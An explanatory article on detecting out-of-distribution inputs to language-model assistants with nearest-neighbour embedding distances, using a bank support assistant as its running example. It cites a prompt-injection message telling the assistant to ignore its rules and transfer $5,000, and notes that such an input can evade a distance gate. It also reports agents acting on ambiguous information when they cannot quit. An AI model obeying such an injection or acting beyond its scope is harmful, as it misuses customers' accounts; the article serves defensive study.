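# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to language-model systems with nearest-neighbour distances

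## Why language-model systems check whether an input is familiar

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system is of the kind its developers built and tested it for. Inputs of that kind are in-distribution (ID). OOD inputs come from a different source or are of a different kind, and good results on ID inputs give little reason to trust the system on OOD ones. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. Several fields have since worked on the problem under different names, and they differ largely in how researchers run their tests. The 1969 definition doesn't specify how to measure a deviation or how large it must be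 to count, so anyone who builds a detector still has to decide both.

The distribution is harder to define for language models. A large model has trained on text from all over the web, so the line between what is inside its training data and what is outside has become blurry, as Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) point out in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*. A company that builds a product on such a model faces the narrower question of whether a message belongs to the job the product does. To answer it with the nearest-neighbour method, the system keeps a store of texts that it handles well, measures how far each new message lies from the closest of them, and holds the message back if the distance is too large.

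### Three messages to a bank's assistant

A bank might put a support assistant on its website, with a language model writing the replies under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer does not see. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for a nearly identical product called BankHelper. It may explain how to check a balance, activate a card or freeze a lost one, but may not move money, reveal account details or give financial advice. It answers anything outside its scope with a fixed apology.

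Most of what customers type fits those rules. Suppose the assistant also receives a random string of characters, a question about the right dose of a blood-pressure drug, and an instruction to ignore all previous rules and transfer $5,000. The last is a prompt injection attempt, a message written to override the system prompt. The assistant should not answer any of them in its usual way, but a language model can produce a fluent reply to each.

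A language model can respond to any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. Its tokeniser can split any string, meaningful or not, into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats until it picks the token that ends the reply. The probabilities add up to one for any input, so the model can always pick a token. It generates refusals the same way, and might write one if its training and instructions have made that text likely enough. The model's probabilities also don't reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) starts from the observation that current models make high-confidence predictions even on inputs unlike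 anything in their training data.

Refusal rates vary widely between models. Lei and colleagues set up 21 assistants like BankHelper and gave each one 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. GPT-5 refused 98% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95%, while Llama-3.1 8B refused 25% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have followed. A bank can probably rely on a strong model to refuse the plain medical question, but not on a small, cheap one. When another model rewrote the questions to look like tasks within each assistant's remit, GPT-5's refusal rate fell to 63% and Llama's to under 2%, while Opus stayed at 95% and Haiku's rose to 78%.

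Random strings can also make some models generate far more text than usual. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave models unreadable prompts that a numerical procedure had assembled from 40 tokens. Typical replies were of ordinary length, with a median of about 330 tokens for the open model GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of the prompts. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used the whole token budget, so the user would have seen nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 0.03% of the prompts, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the strings. Some models wrote that they were confused or stuck, then kept generating. Eshra and colleagues caution that their prompts are a constructed benchmark, so the percentages don't show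 how often a real bank would see such long outputs.

Mistakes can do more harm when an assistant can act as well as write. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with tools and found a strong "compulsion to act". In one task, an agent with no option to quit was asked to give delivery access to an Alice Smith. It went ahead on ambiguous information and risked letting in the wrong person. Explicit instructions on when to quit helped a good deal.

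*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to check a message before the model starts to write, using the example of a shop assistant that receives a request for medical advice. Rejecting or rerouting the request early saves the computation needed for a full reply, and it avoids an answer that nobody has reason to rely on. The check adds little time. In the paper's measurements, simple scores added about 1% to 4% to the 9.6 milliseconds the model needed to read an input. Barkley and colleagues measured an extra 5.4 milliseconds for a more elaborate detector on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, using one graphics card. Both figures slightly understate the time the method can take, because these detectors reuse numbers that the language model has already computed while reading the prompt. A separate encoder adds its own pass, though this is still little computation compared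 with generating a reply of several hundred tokens.

Another advantage of a distance computation over asking the model to enforce its own rules is that it does not follow instructions, so a customer cannot persuade it to make an exception. However, an attacker can still influence the result, because the distance depends on how the message is worded.

### From message to decision

The gate checks each customer message before it reaches the language model. To set it up, the bank collects past customer queries that the assistant handled properly and runs each through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. A good encoder places texts of similar meaning close together. The stored embeddings form the reference set. When a new message arrives, the gate embeds it with the same encoder and finds its k nearest neighbours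 in the reference set. The kNN distance is the distance to the k-th neighbour or, in some versions, the mean distance to all k. If it is above a threshold, the gate defers the message, which means the system withholds the normal automatic answer and instead passes the message to a person or another model, asks a clarifying question, or politely declines to answer. Otherwise, the message goes to the language model.

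Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) developed this method for image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It is appealing largely because the threshold is set from ID data alone, typically at a value that accepts 95% of it. A bank can set the threshold using a calibration set of ID queries kept out of the reference set, without collecting out-of-distribution messages.

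Nearest-neighbour detection depends on the assumption, which Sun and colleagues state openly, that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the ID data. This may hold for one encoder and fail for another, since two texts that are close by one measure of distance can be far apart by another. It also holds better for some inputs than for others, so researchers distinguish far-OOD from near-OOD. Shaheen and Mendelson call an input far-OOD when it differs from the ID data in both meaning and general domain, and near-OOD when it shares the style and differs only in meaning. For the bank, the random string and the drug question are far-OOD. A request for mortgage advice is near-OOD because it uses the customers' vocabulary and tone, but BankHelper must still decline it. The injection attempt is harder to classify because a demand to transfer $5,000 contains a good deal of ordinary banking language.

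### Unfamiliar, unanswerable and harmful

A large kNN distance means that a message is unfamiliar, that is, unlike the texts in the reference set. It does not show that the message is unanswerable, meaning that the assistant lacks the information or authority to deal with it, or harmful, meaning that a compliant answer would do damage. The gate is useful because these three properties often occur together, but an ordinary message can have one without the others.

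BankHelper cannot answer "Why did my card payment fail yesterday?" because it has no access to the account, even though the question resembles hundreds of stored queries. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests workplace agents with questions like this, which are related to the task but impossible to answer from the information the agent has. A question in heavy slang about how to activate a card may be far from every stored query and still deserve the standard reply. A thief who asks how to change the phone number on an account can also use the same words as its owner.

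An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a query's familiarity can be a poor guide to whether a system supports it. They used Banking77, a collection of customer queries sorted into 77 intents (the things a customer might want), and treated 38 intents as supported and 39 as unsupported. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of supported queries, a nearest-neighbour score rejected only 9% of the unsupported ones. It rejected 73% of a set of banking queries that another model had reworded without changing what the customer wanted. A bank would want the system to accept the reworded queries and reject the unsupported ones. The size of the effect may not carry over to other encoders, because the experiment used a language model's internal vectors and paraphrases from a single model, whose typical phrasing may account for part of the distance. The underlying mechanism, that distance depends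 on wording as well as intent, is general.

There is sharper disagreement about whether OOD detection can identify harm. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating safety as OOD detection, by learning what acceptable prompts look like and flagging any that differ. It argues that adversarial prompts are OOD by definition because they must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is plausible for attacks that depend on garbled text or elaborate encodings, but much less so for the $5,000 message, which is plain English, and it fails for the thief. The paper's tests also take their safe examples from instructions written for chatbots and many of their harmful ones from social-media posts, so a detector could do well by recognising where a text came from rather than whether it is harmful. The operator of a gate built from past bank queries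 has better reason to interpret a deferral as "unlike our usual traffic" and use another check for danger.

### Measuring a gate

Suppose the bank labels 1,000 messages by hand, finds that 900 are ID and 100 OOD, and runs them all through its gate. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Gate lets through | Gate defers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID messages | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| OOD messages | 30 | 70 | 100 |

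The false deferral rate is the share of ID messages that the gate defers, here 45 of 900, or 5%. ID coverage is the share of ID messages that it does not defer, 95%. The detection rate is the share of OOD messages that the gate defers, 70 of 100, or 70%. The deferral rate is the share of all messages that the gate defers, 115 of 1,000, or 11.5%. It is the only one of these rates that changes when OOD messages become more or less common.

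All of these numbers depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A gate can have a high AUROC and still let through nearly all OOD inputs. In a hypothetical test, 90 of 100 ID queries have a kNN distance below 0.3, the other ten (oddly worded ones) lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and all 100 OOD messages lie between 0.4 and 0.5. The OOD message has the larger distance in 90% of ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that lets 95 of the ID queries through must be above 0.6, so it also lets every OOD message through. Li and colleagues found something similar with real data.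 With newsgroup posts as ID and sentence pairs from a reasoning test as OOD, their nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.80 but rejected practically none of the OOD texts at the threshold calibrated on ID data.

For this reason, many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but the definition of a positive varies. Sun and colleagues count ID inputs as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. In the terms above, this is one minus the detection rate at 95% ID coverage. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, then report the share of safe prompts it flags, which is the false deferral rate at a 95% detection rate. Li and colleagues also use this second definition.

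In the imaginary example, the same detector on the same messages has an FPR95 of 100% by the first convention and 10% by the second. So the average of 29% that Sun and colleagues report for their basic method on small images and the 2% that Ganguly and colleagues report on a set of offensive posts measure different errors, as well as coming from different data. The first convention also better fits a bank that has only its own past queries, since it can fix ID coverage from those alone. To find the point at which a gate catches 95% of bad messages, the bank would first need a representative collection of bad messages.

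## Computing the nearest-neighbour distance

Computing the kNN distance takes six steps. The bank does the first two once, when it sets up the gate, and the gate repeats the other four for every message.

1. Run each of the n reference texts through the encoder to get n vectors.
2. Divide each vector by its own length, so that every vector has length one, and store the results.
3. When a message arrives, embed it with the same encoder and scale its vector to length one as well.
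4. Compute the distance from this vector to every stored vector.
5. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
6. Return the k-th distance in the list.

If φ(x) is the embedding of a text x, the scaled vector is z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and the kNN distance is r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. Sun and colleagues, like many later papers, negate this distance so that a higher score means a more familiar input. The change of sign doesn't affect the decisions.

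Vectors of length one differ only in direction, so the distance between two of them depends only on the angle θ between them. The squared distance between any vectors u and v is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v. When both lengths are one, u·v is the cosine of the angle, which gives

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ).

The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, about 1.414 for two at right angles, and 2 for two that point in opposite directions. Sorting by distance therefore gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity, which many text-search systems use.

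Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bank has five reference vectors, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees on a circle of radius one, and k is 3. One message is embedded at 25 degrees and another at 120 degrees.

| Reference vector | Distance to the message at 25° | Distance to the message at 120° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.433 | 1.732 |
| 10° | 0.261 | 1.638 |
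| 20° | 0.087 | 1.532 |
| 30° | 0.087 | 1.414 |
| 40° | 0.261 | 1.286 |

The three smallest distances for the first message are 0.087, 0.087 and 0.261, so its kNN distance is 0.261. For the second they are 1.286, 1.414 and 1.532, so its kNN distance is 1.532. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would let the first message through and defer the second.

Researchers use several versions of the score. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. *MOOD* (2026), which compares 17 detectors for models that predict the properties of materials, uses the mean distance to the nearest 20 or 50 neighbours. A third version subtracts the neighbours' mean cosine similarity from one. In the toy case, the mean distances are 0.145 for the first message and 1.411 for the second, and the cosine version gives 0.014 and 1.000. All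 three versions rank the second message as more unusual, but a threshold chosen for one version doesn't apply to another.

### Distance as a measure of density

The kNN distance also gives a rough estimate of density, that is, of how thickly ID texts cluster around a point. Imagine a ball around the message that is just large enough to contain its k nearest reference vectors. The radius r of the ball is the kNN distance. The ball contains a share k/n of the reference set, and its volume is c·r^d, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant that depends on d. Dividing the share by the volume gives

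density ≈ k / (n·c·r^d).

For vectors of length one, d is one less than the number of entries in the embedding, because fixing the length removes a degree of freedom. On the toy circle, d is 1 and c is 2, because the "ball" is an arc that extends a distance r to either side. The estimated density is about 1.15 per radian at 25 degrees and 0.20 at 120 degrees.

Since k, n, c and d are the same for every message, a larger r always means a lower estimated density, so the gate can use r alone. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) notes that an outlier score should ideally preserve the ranking by density but need not be a proper probability density.

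This is fortunate, because the density values would be close to useless in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, studied how quickly such estimates approach the true density as the data grow. Sun and colleagues cite them for an error rate with two terms, (k/n)^(1/d) and √(1/k), so k should be large but a tiny fraction of n. With a k of 10 and embeddings of 768 numbers, the first term is 0.99 for 10,000 stored texts and 0.985 for a million. The theory therefore guarantees very little accuracy at realistic sizes unless text embeddings vary along far fewer than 768 directions.

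A few directions in the embedding space probably hold most of the information needed to detect OOD inputs. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built gates for question-answering services and tried keeping only the few directions along which the embedded documents varied most. A simple detector that used about seven directions came within three to five percentage points of the accuracy of kNN in all 768, though it had some advantage because it also learned from labelled OOD questions.

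Sun and colleagues use the density estimate to prove a theorem about optimal decisions. Suppose that a fraction ε of all traffic is OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a message with embedding z is ID is

P(ID | z) = (1 − ε)·p_in(z) / [(1 − ε)·p_in(z) + ε·p_out(z)],

where p_in and p_out are the densities of ID and OOD messages. An optimal classifier lets a message through when this probability reaches some chosen level. Nobody knows p_out in advance, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD inputs spread evenly over the regions where ID inputs are rare and do not occur anywhere else. The probability then depends on p_in alone. The theorem states that, with a suitable threshold, the kNN rule makes exactly the same decisions as the optimal classifier would if it used the estimated densities.

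The result follows almost directly from the assumption, but ordinary customers and attackers may not satisfy that assumption. People who ask a bank's assistant for something outside its scope mostly ask about money, so their messages cluster near the ID ones. Suppose one small region of the embedding space receives 450 ordinary card queries and 100 requests for mortgage advice each month, while another region of the same size receives 90 oddly worded card queries and one OOD message. A message in the second region is more likely to be ID (99%) than a message in the first (82%). But ID queries are sparser in the second region, so a message there will usually have a larger kNN distance, and the gate will defer it first.

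### The first tests on deep networks

Statisticians used nearest-neighbour distances to find anomalies well before anyone applied them to deep networks in this way. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, found that methods based on these distances compared favourably with other leading methods on synthetic data, and derived error guarantees for finite samples. Sun and colleagues applied the idea to deep-network embeddings and found that it does not work well with the unmodified embeddings of a standard classifier.

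All of the tests used images. The largest used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, as ID data and four other image collections as OOD data. Contrastive training pulled together the network's embeddings of images from the same category and pushed other pairs apart. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the kNN rule also accepted 38.47% of OOD images on average. SSD+, a method that uses the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 63.24% with the same network. The kNN rule's rate ranged from 16% for texture images to 59% for photographs of places.

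OOD inputs that resembled the ID data were harder to detect here too. The ID data was CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. The contrastive version of kNN accepted 11% of OOD images as ID on average across five fairly dissimilar collections. It accepted 39% of images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different categories.

Scaling the vectors to length one mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Omitting it raised the ImageNet error by 61.05 percentage points, to almost 100%. The network gave ID images longer vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. For example, two vectors with lengths 10 and 11 and an angle of 10 degrees between them are about 2.1 apart, which is further than two vectors of length one at right angles. Many text encoders already return vectors of length one, so scaling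 their output changes nothing.

Sun and colleagues found that using a random 1% of the reference images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave an error of 39.18%, almost the same as using the full set. The mean distance to the k nearest neighbours did about as well as the distance to the k-th, but they prefer the k-th distance because their theorem applies to it.

### The Mahalanobis alternative

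A gate can summarise the reference set instead of storing it. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group in units of the group's spread. Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between them. A point 5 units from the centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.25 if it lies in the first direction and 25 if it lies in the second.

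The usual OOD detector of this kind fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution to each class of ID data. It computes the mean μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction and which all classes share. The score of an embedding z is its squared distance to the nearest class:

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

To use it, the bank would have to label its stored queries by intent. It could also fit one Gaussian to all the queries together, but this can fail when they form separate groups. If half the queries are about cards and half about loans, the overall mean falls in the gap between them, and a message that resembles neither can look typical even though its kNN distance would be large. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses nearest neighbours for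 this reason, because its examples of insecure program code occupy many separate regions of the embedding space. The embeddings within a single class can also be non-Gaussian. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their image embeddings, and it rejected the Gaussian shape.

Later work has narrowed, and in places reversed, kNN's advantage on images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) scaled the vectors to length one before fitting the Gaussians and tested 44 image models. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, the scaling reduced the average share of OOD images that the Mahalanobis detector accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for kNN. For a contrastively trained network of the same type as the one in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, the share fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, just below kNN's 47.0%. The two papers used different OOD images, and Müller and Hein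 warn that most of their OOD sets contain some ID images. Their improvement was even clearer on NINCO, a set without such images. kNN's wide margin in the 2022 test is therefore poor evidence that it generally beats a Mahalanobis detector, even for images.

On text, neither method is consistently better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection through Soft Clustering with Non-Negative Kernel Regression*, Gulati, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared them on Banking77, the assistant queries of CLINC150, and posts from 20 internet newsgroups. For Banking77 and the newsgroups, they treated some categories as ID and the rest as OOD. Hofmann and colleagues used a model trained to summarise news articles, with other news, Reddit posts and chat conversations as OOD. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used questions from other subjects, and Ganguly and colleagues tested whether toxic texts score as OOD.

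| Test | Measure | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, half the intents ID (Gulati and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| CLINC150 (Gulati and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Newsgroups, half the groups ID (Gulati and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.814 | 0.732 |
| News summariser, embeddings of the input (Hofmann and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.804 | 0.884 |
| News summariser, embeddings of the output (Hofmann and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.885 | 0.860 |
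| Questions about COVID-19 vaccines (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Questions about substance use (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | Accuracy | 0.976 | 0.800 |
| Six toxicity tests (Ganguly and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.73 |

The two methods score almost the same on Banking77, the test closest to the bank's problem. Gulati and colleagues had fine-tuned their encoder on the ID intents, which may well have helped both methods. kNN's lead on the toxicity tests has little practical use, because at a threshold that caught 95% of the toxic texts, both methods also flagged more than 80% of the safe ones. The published scores alone don't show which method the bank should choose, but it has some reason to prefer kNN if it has no intent labels or expects its queries to form many groups of uneven shape.

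### Choosing k

With a small k, a few bad entries in the reference set can let OOD messages through. Suppose the toy reference set mistakenly includes a nonsense message at 118 degrees. With k = 1, the message at 120 degrees now has a distance of 0.035 and passes. With k = 3, its distance is 1.414, and the gate still defers it. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) reports the same problem in a detector for AI-generated images. Accuracy was poor at k = 1 because some fakes lay close to outliers in the reference set. It was roughly constant for every k tested from 10 to 50.

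A large k can make the gate reject legitimate but rare queries. Suppose the bank adds two stored queries on an unusual topic to the original five, at 200 and 205 degrees. A new query on that topic, at 202 degrees, has a distance of 0.035 with k = 1. With k = 3 the distance is 1.963, because the third neighbour has to come from the original five. So k should be no larger than the number of stored examples of the rarest kind of query that the bank wants the gate to accept. In Gulati and colleagues' division of Banking77, the training set has about 9,000 queries, or 117 per intent on average, but a real bank's queries are likely to be spread much less evenly across intents.

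The best k also grows with the reference set. Sun and colleagues used a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, never more than the number of reference images per category. They reduced k from 1,000 to 10 for the 1% sample, which agrees with the density formula, since r stays about the same if k and n shrink by the same factor. Text researchers have often used much smaller values. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues set k to 3, and Gulati and colleagues set it to 1.

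*Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that finding the best k requires OOD examples. An operator may not have any, but the bank can still rule out bad values of k with ID data alone. It could try several values between 5 and 50, set the threshold for each from the calibration set, and check whether the gate defers rare intents much more often than common ones. If it does, k is probably too large, or the reference set has too few examples of the rare intents.

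### Memory and search time

An embedding of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so ten thousand stored queries need about 31 megabytes and a million need about 3 gigabytes. A direct search compares the message with every stored vector, so the work is proportional to the number of stored vectors times the length of the embedding. For ten thousand queries this is under eight million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in a few milliseconds or less.

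Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured an average of 27 microseconds per query for kNN and 684 for the Mahalanobis distance. Asking GPT-4o whether the query was in scope took 3.2 seconds. The first two figures exclude the time to compute the embedding, and the collections were probably small (one knowledge base had 629 question-answer pairs). kNN slows down as more texts are stored, but the Mahalanobis distance does not. With 15,000 stored queries, Gulati and colleagues found kNN about eleven times slower than the Mahalanobis distance.

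A large store need not cause much delay. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, processing an image took 10.5 milliseconds in total when the search covered the full set of over a million images, compared with 7.0 for the 1% sample. Larger systems can use approximate search. One common method sorts the stored vectors into cells in advance and then searches only the cells closest to the message. This may miss some true neighbours, but if the search still computes exact distances to the vectors it finds, a miss can only raise the k-th distance, so any resulting mistakes are extra deferrals. The bank should run its calibration set through the same approximate search so that the threshold accounts for these misses.

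### Compressing the reference set

A random sample is the simplest way to shrink the reference set, but it may drop rare intents. Gulati and colleagues developed a more careful method from an existing clustering technique, NNK-Means (NNK is short for non-negative kernel regression). It replaces the stored texts with a smaller number of representative vectors, or centres. Ordinary k-means assigns each text to the nearest centre, while NNK-Means approximates it by a weighted mix of several nearby centres, with no negative weights.

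The method finds the centres by alternating between two steps. It holds the centres fixed and looks for the weights that best reproduce each embedding, then holds the weights fixed and moves the centres to reduce the remaining error. In matrix form, it minimises ‖X − DW‖², where the columns of X are the reference embeddings, the columns of D are the centres and W contains the weights. Once the centres are found, the gate no longer needs the original embeddings. When a message arrives, the gate finds the nearest centres, looks for the weighted mix of them that best reproduces the message's embedding, and uses the remaining error as the score instead of the kNN distance. A message that lies between several centres can get a low score even if it isn't very close to any of them.

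On CLINC150, 2,000 centres replaced 15,000 stored queries, a reduction of 87%. The AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.979 for kNN, and scoring the whole test set took 0.60 seconds instead of 7.01. On Banking77, with half the intents as ID, the AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.923 for kNN, and on the newsgroup posts it was 0.810, compared with 0.814. Gulati and colleagues also tried a version that penalises rarely used centres and deletes those that no text uses any more. In one newsgroup test, this version ended with fewer than 100 centres and an AUROC similar to that of the 2,000-centre version.

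Most of the savings seem to come from clustering in general rather than from NNK-Means in particular. Ordinary k-means took 0.72 seconds on CLINC150 and matched kNN's AUROC of 0.979. The kNN baseline also used k = 1, the setting most vulnerable to stray reference texts, so a larger k might have closed the small gaps in accuracy. Compression on Banking77 was modest, with 2,000 centres for roughly 4,500 ID queries. NNK-Means had a clearer advantage with an encoder that Gulati and colleagues had not fine-tuned, scoring an AUROC of 0.725 on the newsgroup posts against 0.691 for kNN.

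Some of the apparent errors in these tests come from the labels. In one newsgroup split, posts from a for-sale group were labelled ID, and posts from groups on medicine and electronics were labelled OOD. NNK-Means gave a score of 0.20 to an advertisement for amplifier boards in the medical group and 0.44 to a jokey request for used beekeeping equipment in the for-sale group, where a higher score means a more unusual post. The test counts this ranking as a mistake, although most readers would put the amplifier advertisement with the for-sale posts.

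A bank with ten thousand stored queries has little need to compress them. With the full set, staff can read the stored queries closest to a deferred message and see how it differs from them, whereas a centre combines many embeddings and may not match any message a customer wrote. When the bank launches a product, it can add new queries and refit only the threshold.

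## How the choice of text embedding changes the result

Even with the same distance formula, whether a message counts as far from the bank's stored queries depends on the encoder. An encoder that places texts mainly by subject puts an angry complaint about a blocked card close to a polite question about one. If tone also strongly affects the placement, the two may be far apart, and the gate may defer the complaint.

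In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) turned 12 text datasets into vectors in 33 ways. They ran ten detectors on each version, including kNN with k = 3, and averaged the ten AUROCs. With ordinary phone messages as ID and spam as OOD, the average ranged from 0.40 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, to 0.91 for a version of the language model LLaMA-2 adapted for embedding. No encoder was best on every dataset. With embeddings from language models, neural-network detectors did no better than simple ones such as kNN. *TAD-Bench* (2025) also found that nearest-neighbour detectors at their default settings were more robust than others to a change of encoder. The bank would therefore probably gain more by comparing encoders than by trying more elaborate detectors.

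### Where the vector comes from

A language model represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. To get one vector for a whole message, the bank has to choose a model, a layer, and a way of combining the token vectors.

The usual choice is a separate sentence encoder trained to compare meanings. Such encoders preserve topic well. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) studied how to pick the best language model for each prompt, using one such encoder and two large collections of prompts, each made up of several benchmarks. On average, 95.5% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own benchmark in one collection, and 97.3% in the other. Encoders preserve sentiment much less well. When Xiao and Fan treated positive film reviews as ID and negative ones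 as OOD, three commercial embedding models from OpenAI averaged between 0.52 and 0.55, and none of the 33 versions exceeded 0.57. Low sensitivity to sentiment suits a bank that wants to serve angry customers too, but an encoder may also miss a change of intent that depends on a word or two.

Another option is to take the vector from the language model that will write the reply. In models such as LLaMA, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole message. The model uses this vector to predict how the text continues, so it carries information about the kind of answer the message calls for. Torti and colleagues removed each prompt's own benchmark from the stored set and then looked for the prompt's neighbours. With the sentence encoder, 76.4% of the neighbours had the same answer format as the prompt (multiple choice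 or free text), compared with 99.9% with the last token's vector from a deep layer of Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for the second collection were 58.9% and 90.2%. A gate built on such vectors might defer a question about card fees because it asks for the answer as a table.

Using the language model's own vectors avoids the need for a second model, but many commercial providers don't expose them. The bank would also have to embed its reference set again whenever it changed the language model. Even a change in numerical precision can affect detection. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) compressed LLaMA-7B to 8-bit numbers in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, the AUROC of a cosine-distance detector fell from 0.990 to 0.960.

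An earlier layer sometimes works better than the last one. Training shapes the final layers most directly for the model's own task, which can remove differences that a detector needs. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* compared the layers of CodeBERT, a 12-layer model for program code, using the vector of a special token at the start of each input. Before the first layer, this vector is identical for every input, so the AUROC was 0.500. It was 0.739 at layer 3 and 0.708 at layer 12. These are the best results among many settings, chosen using the OOD test data, so the 0.03 difference is weak evidence for any particular layer. The best layer for customer queries could also be quite different.

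The main alternative to using one token's vector is averaging the vectors of all the tokens. In Xiao and Fan's spam test, the final token beat the average for all nine language-model variants they tried. But with encyclopedia entries, one LLaMA-3 variant scored 0.95 with the average and 0.75 with the final token. Torti and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard ways of combining token vectors grouped prompts more by language and format than by topic. So if the bank serves customers in Spanish, its reference set should contain Spanish queries, even if the English ones already cover every intent.

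### Pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders

Researchers used to fine-tune an encoder on the ID data before using it to detect OOD texts, usually by training it to classify ID texts. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared this with using the pre-trained model unchanged. The model was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and one of the detectors was the kNN distance. The table gives the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of OOD texts that the detector accepted at 95% ID coverage.

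| ID texts | OOD texts | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Assistant queries (CLINC150) | 1.000 (0%) | 0.953 (25%) |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 (0%) | 0.922 (41%) |
| Film reviews | Single sentences from other film reviews | 0.967 (21%) | 0.865 (74%) |
| News items in some categories | News items in other categories | 0.816 (85%) | 0.925 (47%) |

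The pre-trained model placed each dataset in its own tight cluster. The centres of the newsgroup categories were on average 1.5 degrees apart, so texts from other datasets stood out. One round of fine-tuning moved the centres about 91 degrees apart. Texts from other datasets then fell between the new clusters, where they were harder to recognise as OOD. More training made them even harder to recognise. For one fine-tuning method, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.955 after one pass through the data to 0.919 after ten.

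The news items show the opposite effect. ID and OOD items came from the same source, and the pre-trained model put them in the same cluster. On average, the OOD items were only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest category centre than the ID items. Fine-tuning increased this gap to about 12 degrees.

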